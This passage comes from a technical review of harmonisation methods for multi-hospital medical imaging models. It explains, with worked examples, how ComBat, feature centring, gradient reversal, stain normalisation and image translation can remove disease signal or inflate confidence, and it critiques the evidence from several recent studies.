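Harmonisation neither helped nor harmed when the sites were balanced. With unbalanced sites, leaving out the diagnosis lowered the AUC by 0.17, to 0.64. Some of that drop occurred because the classifier could no longer use site as a shortcut to the diagnosis, since site alone would give an AUC of 0.91 in this design. But 0.64 is also below the 0.71 of the balanced experiment, which suggests that harmonisation removed signs of dementia as well. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people.

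Nieto and colleagues found a starker result when predicting age in healthy people from four collections whose age ranges didn't overlap. The average error was 6.2 years without harmonisation. It rose to 15.9 years after ComBat without age as a covariate, when the model learned to predict roughly the average age for everybody. Giving ComBat the test subjects' true ages reduced the error to 4.3 years, but a clinic couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the ages it was trying to predict.

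PrettYharmonize is the researchers' own method for avoiding the problem. It corrects each test patient's features once for every possible diagnosis and makes a prediction from each corrected version. A second model, trained on predictions made under both correct and incorrect assumed diagnoses, combines these into a final prediction. On simulated data where only the site effect was related to the label, the method lowered accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected without the site effect.

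The method does not use test patients' diagnoses, so it avoids that form of leakage. Its score of 0.84 is still hard to interpret because the test patients came from the same two sites, with the same link between site and disease. A method that relied on this link would also score well. Testing on patients from a third site would be a better test of the method.

### Too much confidence in the corrected data

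Including the diagnosis in the correction model preserves the average difference between diseased and healthy patients, but a later analysis may then overstate how certain that difference is. The estimated shift for hospital B always has some small error, and subtracting the estimate moves all of B's readings by that error. Since most of B's patients are ill, the error looks like an effect of the disease.

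Nygaard and colleagues worked out how large the problem is. When a study compares two groups, hospital *s* with *n*<sub>s1</sub> diseased and *n*<sub>s0</sub> healthy patients contributes an effective sample size of

ν<sub>s</sub> = 1 / ( 1/*n*<sub>s1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>s0</sub> )

With 100 patients each, hospitals A and B each contribute 16 to the effective sample size, for a total of 32. An analysis that treats the corrected data as if it all came from one hospital instead uses 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. Its confidence intervals are therefore 20% too narrow, and ten times as many patients would not change that percentage. A hospital with only diseased patients adds nothing to the true effective sample size but increases the one used in this analysis.

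The consequences can be serious when a study tests thousands of features. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which the treatments were spread very unevenly across batches. After ComBat with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs, compared with 11 when the researchers left the data uncorrected and included batch in the statistical test. In a less uneven experiment, the counts were 1,003 with ComBat and 377 with batch in the test. When they replaced the measurements with random numbers, they still found too many small *p*-values after ComBat.

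These were gene measurements, but the arithmetic is the same for image features. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* uses "one-step" for methods that estimate the batch effect within the final analysis, and Nygaard and colleagues recommend this approach when the groups are unevenly spread across batches. It suits studies of whether a feature is related to a disease. It is harder to use in a diagnostic model for new hospitals, because the analysis has no batch estimate for a hospital that wasn't in its data.

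### Hospitals with no comparable patients

A covariate helps only if the model describes its effect correctly. Standard ComBat assumes linear effects and extrapolates them to ages or severities missing from one hospital's data.

Suppose a brain region doesn't shrink until the age of 60 and then loses one unit a year. Hospital A scans people whose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and hospital B scans the same number of people, spread evenly from 60 to 80. Their scanners are identical. A's patients have lost nothing and B's have lost 10 units on average. A regression with one straight line for age and a shift for each hospital estimates a loss of 0.2 units a year, because A's wider age range gives its patients more weight in the estimate. The average patient at B is 30 years older, which accounts for 6 of the 10 units. The regression attributes the other 4 to B's scanner, and the correction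 removes 4 units of real shrinkage from every B patient's measurement.

Bridgeford and colleagues simulated this kind of error with 1,000 measurements from two batches. When the covariate had a straight-line effect, ComBat worked even if the batches barely overlapped. When the effect was curved, ComBat estimated the difference between batches incorrectly unless the overlap was nearly perfect, and with very little overlap the corrected batches were about as far apart as the original ones. A version that fits curves to the covariates had the same problem. Both versions could also introduce a difference between batches that had none.

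*Matching cComBat* estimates the site effect only from comparable people. It first discards people whose age, sex or other recorded characteristics would be very unusual at one of the sites. It then pairs the remaining people across sites, estimates ComBat's parameters from the pairs, and applies them to others who resemble those pairs. In simulations, this removed nearly all of the site effect and preserved the true relationship between the covariate and the measurement. Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as the stage of a tumour.

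For hospitals A and B in the brain example, matching would find almost nobody to pair and would give no correction. Real cases of this kind include the 242 pairs of brain-scan collections that Bridgeford and colleagues declined to judge. In one pair, one collection contained only women and the other only men, and their ages didn't overlap. A conventional test that adjusted for age and sex had almost never found a site effect between such collections, and a reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that no site effect existed.

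The choice of method also changes scientific conclusions. The researchers used several methods to correct data from five North American collections with similar participants, then looked for brain connections that differ between the sexes. Three versions of ComBat produced similar lists of the 100 strongest connections, which were closer to the list from uncorrected data than to the list from matching. Nobody knows the true list, so this comparison doesn't show which list was right.

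### Stomach slides from five Korean hospitals

*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* tests mean-centring in a realistic setting. The researchers collected 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals and trained networks to tell cancer from normal tissue.

| Hospital | Slides | Malignant | Scanner magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
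| A | 2,636 | 31% | 20× |
| B | 1,183 | 29% | 40× |
| C | 334 | 37% | 20× |
| D | 685 | 49% | 20× |
| E | 198 | 29% | 40× |

The team first brought all slides to the same physical scale, which left differences such as stain and lighting to correct. A pathology foundation model then turned each small square of tissue into 4,608 numbers. The team centred these numbers by subtracting each hospital's average, and another network combined the results into a prediction for each slide. In the leave-one-hospital-out tests, the team computed the excluded hospital's average from its own slides, without using any of their diagnoses.

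Centring cut a site classifier's accuracy from 91% to 71%. It also cut the distance between the hospitals' average features from 35.96 to 0.54, but that drop was almost guaranteed because centring aligns those averages.

Diagnostic performance hardly changed, with the mean AUC over the five hospitals rising from 0.8204 to 0.8274, a gain of 0.0070 (95% interval −0.0015 to 0.0157). Hospital C gained most (0.784 to 0.806). Hospital E got worse (0.860 to 0.850), but it had only 57 malignant slides, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs of the same configuration differed by about 0.007, as much as the average gain.

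Two simpler ways of combining the squares produced slightly larger gains, 0.0081 from taking the maximum of each feature and 0.0086 from a weighted average. Only the gain from taking the maximum remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These averages come from AUCs calculated separately for each hospital, which are poor at detecting over-correction. With all the slides ranked together, the main network's gain shrank to 0.0037 and the weighted average lost 0.0077. This would be expected if centring had removed some of the difference in cancer rates between hospitals. The evidence is weak, though, because hospital A supplies half of the slides and each hospital's scores came from a separately trained network.

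The five hospitals are also an easy case for centring. The share of malignant slides differs by at most two percentage points between A, B and E, so centring risked little loss of clinical signal. The exception is hospital D. By the rule from the 10-unit example, centring shifts D's slides relative to A's by about 18% of the average difference between malignant and normal slides.

### Is the remaining hospital information irrelevant?

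The team also tried stronger corrections than centring. Whitening rescales and recombines each hospital's features so that they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. CORAL keeps the correlations between features but matches them across hospitals. These corrections made the hospital even harder to recognise but didn't improve the diagnosis. The mean AUC was 0.8248 with whitening and 0.8144 with CORAL, against 0.8274 with centring alone.

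The researchers conclude that the remaining differences identify the hospital but are "task-irrelevant". Removing more hospital information brought no benefit here, but that doesn't show the information was irrelevant. Removing irrelevant information should leave the AUC unchanged, and with CORAL it fell by 0.013, nearly twice the spread between repeated runs. The cause could be lost diagnostic signal or the side effects of reshaping thousands of features at once.

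In the study's error analysis, many of the false alarms that remained at hospitals A and C after centring came from normal tissue whose supporting tissue and architecture resembled a tumour's. The researchers attribute these errors to the composition of the tissue, not to the scanner. If such differences in tissue also help to identify a hospital, some of the remaining hospital information bears directly on telling cancer from normal tissue. Information that doesn't help with that task might still matter for identifying a tumour's subtype or predicting the patient's survival.

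### Ten slides from a new hospital

Centring requires an average for each hospital. The team estimated it from 10, 50, 100 or all of a hospital's unlabelled slides. The mean AUC with ten slides was within 0.001 of the mean AUC with all slides, so a new hospital could join with a few slides, without diagnoses or retraining.

Ten slides from the new hospital were enough partly because using that hospital's own average made so little difference. When the researchers used no slides from it and subtracted the average of the four training hospitals instead, the AUC of their main system, which averages the predictions of two networks, fell by only 0.0019.

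Using ten slides would be riskier where the average matters more. In the 10-unit example, the share of diseased patients in a random sample of ten from hospital B would typically be off by 13 percentage points, which would change the correction by 1.3 units. If the ten slides all came from cancer operations, the error would be larger and would not average out.

### Embeddings of brain activity

Researchers usually apply ComBat to measurements with a known meaning, such as the thickness of a brain region. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied it to the features of BrainLM and SwiFT, two foundation models for functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. One of the test collections, ADHD-200, has scans from nine sites of children and adolescents, some of whom have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers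 trained classifiers to recognise the site and the diagnosis.

| Model and classifier | Site accuracy before and after ComBat (%) | Diagnosis accuracy before and after ComBat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.3 → 28.5 | 66.7 → 65.8 |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9 → 64.0 | 67.5 → 68.4 |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.5 → 25.4 | 71.1 → 61.0 |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1 → 52.2 | 68.4 → 65.8 |

After ComBat correction, a linear classifier identified the site no better than always guessing the largest one, which is right about 28% of the time. A nonlinear classifier still identified the site in more than half of the cases. ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each feature separately, but a nonlinear classifier can also use the way features vary together. An extension called CovBat also aligns those joint patterns between sites.

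Tao and colleagues describe diagnostic accuracy as essentially unaffected. That is fair for BrainLM but not for SwiFT, whose linear classifier lost 10 points and fell below the 64% accuracy of calling every child healthy.

It is unclear what the classifier lost. Two of the nine sites contributed no children with ADHD, and the proportion with ADHD at the other seven ranged from about a quarter to just over half. Guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right 67% of the time. Before the correction, three of the four classifiers did little or no better than that, so their accuracy may have depended little on signs of ADHD.

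The schizophrenia collection FBIRN allows a cleaner comparison because patients and healthy people are evenly split at nearly every site. On FBIRN, ComBat cut the accuracy of SwiFT's linear site classifier from 49.5% to 13.4%, while diagnostic accuracy stayed at 64.9%. This is consistent with the 10-unit example, in which centring removes no diagnostic signal when prevalence is equal across sites.

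The researchers also used the features to predict direct measurements of brain activity. In ADHD-200, BrainLM's features explained 28.5% of the variation in regional activity before ComBat and 11.5% afterwards. For the strength of connections between regions, the figure fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. Tao and colleagues attribute the high initial values to the scanners. Some of the lost signal may have been biological, though, since the average age at the nine sites ranged from under 9 to nearly 17.

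### Which variable to correct for

A developer could correct by scanner manufacturer, slice thickness or any other recorded setting instead of by hospital, and this can be safer. If hospitals A and B both use the same two kinds of scanner, and doctors don't choose the scanner according to the patient's illness, then each kind of scanner is used on the same mix of patients. Centring by scanner then preserves the difference in prevalence between the hospitals.

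*Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues, 2026) presents ParsiComBat, a program that automatically chooses which recorded settings to correct for. It works on radiomic features, which are measurements of a tumour's brightness and texture calculated by fixed formulas. The program ranks the settings by how strongly the features differ from one value of a setting to another, drops settings that duplicate one another, and tries ComBat with every ordered combination of up to three. It then scores each combination, giving a weight of 0.9 to how much of the site effect is removed and 0.1 to how well the correlations between features are preserved. If no combination scores above a threshold, the program leaves the data unchanged.

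In simulations with an artificial batch effect, ParsiComBat picked the right variable in 92.9% of 17,500 trials. Nearly all its misses were weak effects that it left uncorrected. In 3,500 trials without a batch effect, it made no correction 99.2% of the time. Skipping the correction is useful in such cases because ComBat can introduce false differences when there is no batch effect.

On CT scans of 422 lung cancer patients, the method selected the reconstruction kernel, the filter that sets how sharp the image is, as the variable to correct for. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues tested for remaining effects by checking whether each patient's nearest neighbours had the expected mix of settings. Correcting for the kernel lowered the failure rate from 0.276 to 0.032, compared with 0.176 after correcting for the manufacturer, the conventional choice, and 0.021 after correcting for six variables.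 Correction was less effective on breast MRI, where adjusting for slice thickness and manufacturer lowered the rate from 0.680 to 0.325, and even seven corrections left it at 0.265. No strategy removed much of the effect of field strength.

As with the stomach slides, cleaner features didn't give better predictions. The models predicted cancer stage, two-year survival and response to chemotherapy, and the chemotherapy predictions were also tested at outside centres. The AUC with ParsiComBat differed from the AUC with the alternatives, including no correction, by between −0.025 and +0.070. The interval for every difference included zero, but some intervals were wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss.

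The simulations couldn't reveal one weakness in the scoring, because they assigned patients to batches at random and so made batch unrelated to disease. In a hospital the two might be related, as when staff use portable X-ray machines for the sickest patients. An acquisition setting like this could rank high because its patients are more ill, and the program would then remove signs of their illness from the features. The part of the score meant to protect the features would hardly change, since shifting a whole group's values up or down can leave the correlations between features almost the same. The program accepts biological covariates, but the main experiments used none. Before applying the program's choice, a developer would need to ask radiographers whether they pick that setting according to the patient's condition.

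## Training networks to hide the hospital, and altering the images

Centring and ComBat adjust features that a network has already produced. Developers can instead train the network to produce features that don't identify the hospital, or alter the images before the network processes them. Both approaches can remove complicated patterns that correcting averages and spreads would miss, but they are harder to inspect. Anyone can see the 11 units that centring subtracts, whereas retraining may change millions of weights, and developers can't tell from those weights which signs of disease were removed along with the hospital-specific variation.

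### Gradient reversal

The usual training method sets two classifiers against each other. An encoder produces the features *z*, sometimes with the help of an *adapter*, a small trainable network that transforms a fixed encoder's output. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from *z* and another predicts the hospital. Their losses, *L*<sub>D</sub> and *L*<sub>H</sub>, are high when their predictions are wrong. During training,

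- the diagnosis classifier changes to lower *L*<sub>D</sub>
- the hospital classifier changes to lower *L*<sub>H</sub>
- the encoder or adapter changes to lower *L*<sub>D</sub> − λ*L*<sub>H</sub>.

The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when the hospital classifier does badly. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much diagnostic accuracy the encoder can lose in order to hide the hospital.

Ganin and colleagues published this method in 2016 as domain-adversarial training. Its only unusual component is a *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the hospital classifier. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when each number in the network changes slightly. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ as they pass backward. The hospital classifier therefore learns to recognise the hospital, while the part of the network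 before the reversal layer learns to produce features that make the hospital harder to recognise.

The method does not distinguish between the reasons a feature might identify the hospital. Suppose that raising one weight in the encoder makes nuclear size appear more strongly in the features, and that this lowers the diagnosis loss at a rate of 0.3 and the hospital loss at a rate of 0.4. The encoder's combined loss then changes at a rate of −0.3 + 0.4λ. With λ at 0.5 the rate is −0.1, and training strengthens nuclear size in the features. With λ at 1 the rate is +0.1, and training weakens it. The calculation is the same whether the hospitals differ in slice thickness or in the grade of their tumours. Sikaroudi (2023) notes in *ALFA* that, in pathology, features peculiar to one hospital can be useful for diagnosis.

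In the ideal case, the method has a simple interpretation. The lowest loss a hospital classifier can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the hospital once the features are known, *H*(*S*) − *I*(*Z*; *S*). Substituting this for *L*<sub>H</sub> and dropping the constant, the encoder minimises

*L*<sub>D</sub> + λ · *I*(*Z*; *S*)

so λ is the price of each bit of hospital information. The target is marginal invariance, and it comes with the unavoidable losses that marginal invariance brings when hospitals have different rates of disease.

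Real hospital classifiers fall short of this ideal. The classifier an encoder trains against may fail to identify the hospital even though the encoder's features still contain plenty of hospital information, which a newly trained probe could find. *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant for breast pathology in which a separate opposing network is first trained to recognise sites and then frozen. A reversal layer helps suppress the same site cues in the diagnostic network's features.

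### Reweighting when one hospital has more disease

In the earlier example, 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have the disease. With equal numbers of patients from each, a classifier that predicts the hospital from the diagnosis alone is right 70% of the time. Gradient reversal penalises the encoder for this accuracy, and the encoder can avoid the penalty only by making the diagnosis less clear in the features.

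If every hospital supplies diagnoses, developers can weight the cases so that each has the same share of diseased patients, or train a separate hospital classifier within each diagnosis. Often the new hospital has images but no diagnoses. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, devised a method for that situation. It aims for class-conditional invariance, which they call generalised label shift, and gives each of A's patients a weight that depends on the diagnosis:

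*w*<sub>y</sub> = *P*<sub>B</sub>(*Y* = *y*) / *P*<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y*)

At hospital A, where 10% of patients are diseased, each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each healthy patient gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Diseased patients then make up half of A's total weight in the hospital classifier's loss, as they do at B, so the diagnosis no longer helps the classifier tell the hospitals apart.

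The weights depend on the prevalence at B, which the method estimates from the classifier's errors at A. Suppose the diagnosis classifier finds 80% of diseased patients at A and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy ones, and at B it calls 45% of patients diseased. If its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same at B, the prevalence π satisfies

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45

which gives π = 0.5. For several diagnoses, this becomes the matrix equation *C w* = μ. Each entry of *C* is the share of A's patients with a given combination of predicted and true diagnosis, and μ holds the share of B's patients given each prediction. The method finds the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equation, and updates them after every pass through the training data.

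Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested reweighting on non-medical images. They kept only 30% of the labelled images from half of the classes, so that class frequencies differed between the labelled and unlabelled collections. The table gives accuracy on the unlabelled collection, in percent.

| Images | No adaptation | Gradient reversal | Reversal with estimated weights | Reversal with true weights |
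|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Objects, synthetic to real | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office and household objects | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On the office and household objects, plain gradient reversal helped little until the researchers added the weights. In a further experiment with digits, nearly all the benefit came from reweighting the counterpart of the hospital classifier, which raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%. Reweighting the main classifier raised it only to 84.5%. These accuracies are somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers reported the best test score reached at any point in training. A developer without diagnoses from the new hospital couldn't identify that point.

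The estimated weights are also correct only if diseased patients at the two hospitals are comparable. If B sees earlier cancers and the classifier finds only 60% of them, it will label 35% of B's patients as diseased, and the formula will estimate the prevalence at 36% when it is actually 50%. Even with correct weights, class-conditional invariance still removes differences in severity between patients with the same diagnosis, as in the example of the referral centre and the local hospital.

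A related approach drops the hospital classifier and penalises the distance between the hospitals' feature distributions. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) fine-tunes pathology foundation models this way, using the local maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions class by class.

### An adapter for pathology foundation models

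In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) applied gradient reversal to features from ten pathology models and from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only an adapter and the two classifiers. The task was to distinguish ductal from lobular breast cancer on TCGA slides from four hospitals. The table gives the AUC before and after adversarial training for seven of the eleven encoders.

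| Encoder | Hospital AUC | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.992 → 0.763 | 0.947 → 0.937 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.965 → 0.674 | 0.973 → 0.955 |
| UNI | 0.948 → 0.579 | 0.982 → 0.961 |
| Virchow | 0.910 → 0.494 | 0.983 → 0.973 |
| MUSK | 0.898 → 0.500 | 0.988 → 0.975 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.831 → 0.512 | 0.931 → 0.931 |
| TITAN | 0.823 → 0.545 | 0.983 → 0.982 |

Zhang and Luber conclude that the method removes hospital information without degrading the diagnosis, but their figures suggest that the diagnosis gets slightly worse. The diagnosis AUC fell for nine of ten encoders, by 0.013 on average. This excludes CONCH, which scored a perfect 1 with and without the method because it had been used to help choose the images. Most of the falls are within the variation between test folds, and accuracy rose about as often as it fell. But the AUCs nearly all moved in the same direction, and for UNI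 the gap to a perfect score more than doubled.

The fall in hospital AUC is also hard to interpret. MUSK's hospital AUC was exactly 0.5 in every fold, as happens when a classifier gives all images the same score. With Virchow, the hospital classifier was right 13% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four hospitals. These results suggest that the classifier had failed, so they aren't evidence that the features contained no hospital information. A new probe trained on the finished features would show whether any remained, but Zhang and Luber don't say whether they trained one.

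The more serious weakness is that the experiment could hardly have revealed over-correction.

- **Patients.** All were White women aged 60 to 79, so the hospitals differed much less than usual in whom they treated. Zhang and Luber also aimed for similar numbers of slides across hospitals and diagnoses. When a diagnosis is equally common everywhere, theory doesn't require any loss from hiding the hospital.
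- **Slides.** There were only 20 from each hospital, 80 in all. The experiment used 4,029 small image patches, but patches from one slide share a patient and a stain.
- **Patches.** The researchers sampled 500 from each slide and kept those where CONCH agreed with the slide's diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.8. About one in ten passed. These were the clearest examples, in which a classifier could lose some signs of the diagnosis and still have enough left.
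- **Task.** Ductal and lobular cancers differ visibly in the tissue, and Howard and colleagues had already found that this distinction survives strict separation of hospitals. The diagnosis loss also protected that distinction during training. Nothing protected tumour grade, receptor status or signs of a poor outcome, and the experiment didn't test for them.

On UNI's features, the adapter was clearly better than two other methods. Canonical correlation analysis, which maps the hospitals' features into a shared space, reduced the hospital AUC to 0.450 but also reduced the diagnosis AUC to 0.470, no better than guessing. Distorting the colours reduced the hospital AUC only to 0.914 and the diagnosis AUC to 0.920. In a similar test on lung cancer, the adapter reduced the hospital AUC from 0.888 to 0.557 and the diagnosis AUC from 0.975 to 0.965.

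Zhang and Luber also varied λ. At 0.1, the training barely hid the hospital, and at 5 it worsened diagnosis. They recommend 1, although they say their main experiments used 0.5. A value that suits this balanced set of clear patches might be too high for data in which hospital and disease are correlated.

The conference version, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), adds a Robustness Index and reports significant gains on it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) had already introduced a measure of that name, which reflects how far biological features such as cancer type outweigh hospital-specific ones. A higher score means that the tissue classes in the test stand out more, but it doesn't show that finer distinctions within those classes have been preserved.

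Zhang also reports that the method is particularly effective at unseen hospitals. The preprint made the same claim, but none of its experiments left a hospital out. A different group, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the text-based method GLMP, did run such a test. They applied gradient reversal to six foundation models and tested them on lymph node and lung slides from hospitals that had supplied no training labels. The AUC fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the average change over all twelve was a drop of about 0.005. That drop is too small to be serious damage, but there was no sign of a benefit.

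### Chest X-rays without diagnoses

The adapter's diagnosis loss discourages the removal of at least one kind of diagnostic signal. Bouaziz and Chebouba used no diagnoses when they pretrained their encoder, a small network called ResNet-18, on X-rays from the NIH and Stanford's CheXpert collection. The network learned to match two altered copies of the same image, while gradient reversal penalised features that identified which collection the image came from. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH images.

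The penalty made the collection harder to identify but didn't improve the average AUC on a third collection, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). It also raised the standard deviation of the AUC there across three training runs from 0.020 to 0.096. With thousands of pneumonia labels, the RSNA set is large enough that most of this spread must come from the training. Bouaziz and Chebouba see the instability as a sign that hiding the site can conflict with keeping predictive signal. Three runs are too few to establish that, and adversarial training can be unstable for other reasons.

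Another problem with the RSNA result is that the images come from the NIH, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat the collection as a new hospital. Shih and colleagues, who described the collection in 2019, had radiologists relabel a selection of NIH X-rays. The test therefore reflects a change of labels more than a change of hospital.

On CheXpert, which comes from another hospital, the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800 with the penalty. But the validation set has only 202 images, eight of them with pneumonia. Moving one of those eight from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.125, more than the whole gain. The NIH validation set is larger but has just 27 pneumonia cases. The researchers also chose the penalty's weight based on a single run, partly using validation scores from the target data, which a developer without diagnoses from the new hospital wouldn't have.

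Pretraining on data from both hospitals gave the clearest benefit. Without any penalty, it raised the RSNA AUC to 0.780, from 0.674 for a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers claim only that the penalty reduces site information and may help in some settings.

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training on pooled data with seven methods meant to help networks work at new sites, including CORAL. On chest X-rays from four sites, none was consistently and significantly better than ordinary training. On intensive care data, some methods helped a little, but only when the researchers had created a strong misleading association. They also cite a test by Koh and colleagues on lymph node slides, in which CORAL and another invariance method were more than ten percentage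 points less accurate than ordinary training.

Those networks are older and smaller than current foundation models, but the 2021 study's warning about choosing settings still applies. The study cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the gains on a popular artificial benchmark disappear when researchers can't tune their methods on the test site. Any method with a λ has the same problem, because the best value depends on a hospital whose diagnoses the developer may not have.

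### Ten models that became both more robust and more accurate

The strongest evidence against a trade-off comes from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, a July 2026 study from the company Waiv. Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology models without diagnostic labels to make them less sensitive to differences between scanners and stains, but doesn't disclose the training recipe. The robustness index rose for every model, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Phikon-v2.

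Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals clustered by hospital, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. After fine-tuning, which used no data from these hospitals, the features clustered by cancer status. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters' agreement with hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with cancer status rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

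Diagnostic performance also improved, but less than the headline figure of 43% suggests. That figure comes from ranking the ten original and ten fine-tuned models against one another, so a small but consistent gain can move a model up many places. The underlying scores changed modestly:

- **Gene activity.** Predictions from small pieces of tissue in nine cancer datasets improved from an average correlation of 0.398 to 0.411, with gains for nine of the ten models.
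- **Whole slides.** The average score over 63 tasks, including tumour grading, mutations, survival and response to treatment, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. All ten models improved.
- **Image patches.** Eight models improved their combined ranking on a benchmark of 16 datasets, one stayed level and one got worse.

These tasks could detect much more damage than a test of telling ductal from lobular cancer. If fine-tuning had removed signs of mutations or gene activity along with the stain, several of these scores should have fallen. Where training and test slides come from the same hospitals, the original models could also have benefited from hospital shortcuts, which makes the improvement more impressive.

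Averages can still hide losses on individual tasks. For predicting *ARID1A* mutations in colon cancer, fine-tuning lowered H-Optimus-0's AUC from 0.779 to 0.736 but raised Virchow2's from 0.652 to 0.745. With such large changes in both directions, a real loss on one task would be hard to distinguish from chance. The survival tasks were even less informative because the models had little signal to lose. Before fine-tuning, their average survival scores ranged from 51 to 57, where guessing gives 50.

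Another experiment tests whether the features keep fine detail, using 480 tissue samples that were each scanned on five machines. Given a small square of tissue from one scanner, the program has to find the same square in the other scanners' images, among neighbouring squares that look almost identical. Features that ignored the scanner by discarding detail would fail. H-Optimus-0's final features scored 0.91 out of 1 before fine-tuning and 0.99 afterwards, so they had become less sensitive to the scanner while still distinguishing very similar pieces of tissue.

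That result is good evidence that removing scanner variation doesn't have to destroy information. It is weaker evidence about hospitals whose patients differ, since both images in a matching pair show the same tissue. The researchers acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't measure performance on a particular task at a new site. They argue that scanner and stain differences are largely a nuisance and that removing them makes biology easier to find. That is plausible for those differences, but it wouldn't justify removing everything that identifies a hospital.

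The study also bears on whether to adjust features or retrain the encoder. After fine-tuning, the network could match tissue across scanners about eight layers earlier than before, which suggests that subtracting a constant from the features is not enough to undo the shift between scanners. The researchers conclude that methods such as CORAL can reduce the scanner's effect but act too late in the network to remove it entirely.

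### Correcting the colours of stained slides

Stain normalisation changes the image rather than the network. The simplest version, Reinhard normalisation, shifts and stretches each colour channel until its average and spread match those of a reference image. Macenko normalisation takes the logarithm of the light passing through each pixel, because the contributions of the slide's two dyes add up on that scale. It then estimates the colour of each dye, calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraws the image with the reference image's dye colours.

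Reinhard normalisation can over-correct in the same way as centring. A patch full of tumour cells has more nuclei than a patch of normal tissue, and therefore more of the blue-purple dye. Matching its average colour to a normal reference makes the nuclei paler. Macenko normalisation helps by separating a dye's colour from its amount, but many implementations then rescale the amounts to match the reference, which can bring back part of the error.

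Neither method removes hospital-specific variation from foundation-model features. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that hospital signatures remained after stain normalisation and dominated the distances between images. This is unsurprising because stain normalisation doesn't correct for slice thickness, fixation or scanner sharpness.

In the more recent GLMP study, Zhang and colleagues tested six foundation models with Macenko normalisation at a hospital left out of the training set. The average AUC rose by about 0.011 on lung slides and hardly changed on lymph node slides. In the Dutch lymph node experiment that tied hospital to disease, Reinhard normalisation was less effective than Macenko, and several models still had an AUC near zero.

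Developers can also vary the colours at random during training, which avoids choosing a reference. The network then processes the same tissue in many shades and can learn to produce similar features for each version. Differences in case mix don't affect these comparisons, because they are always between versions of the same tissue. However, the network can learn to ignore only the kinds of variation that the developer included.

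### Translating images into another hospital's style

Image translation goes further and redraws the whole image. A *generative adversarial network* trains a generator to turn images from hospital B into images that look like hospital A's, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real images from A. Researchers have used such networks to make slide images from different laboratories look as if they had the same stain. A popular version, CycleGAN, doesn't need paired images of the same patient. It also trains a second generator to translate images from A to B, and penalises both generators when an image translated to the other hospital's style and back doesn't match the original.

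The discriminator learns anything that separates the two sets of images, including disease. If A's images show no tumours, a tumour in a translated image marks it as fake, and the generator can lower its loss by removing the tumour. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated this with brain MRI. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of scan into another and varied the share of target images that contained tumours. The networks added tumours to scans of healthy brains when tumours were over-represented among the target images, and removed real tumours from patients' scans when the target images were healthy.

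If tumours are visible in 50% of hospital B's images and 10% of hospital A's, translating B's images to match A's perfectly as a set must erase tumours from at least 40% of all B's images, because only 10% can still show them. Requiring that the translated images can be turned back into the originals doesn't reliably prevent this, because a generator can hide traces of a tumour in faint pixel patterns, which are then used to restore it.

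Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. The same risk applies to diagnostic networks, because translation can remove the lesion they need to detect. Translation networks have improved since 2018, but matching the target hospital's images more closely doesn't solve the problem if the two hospitals have different mixes of patients. Choosing comparable patients from both hospitals reduces the risk, as does training on scans of the same people from both machines. Developers also need to measure whether the original scanner can still be identified from a translated scan.

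### Describing the tissue in words

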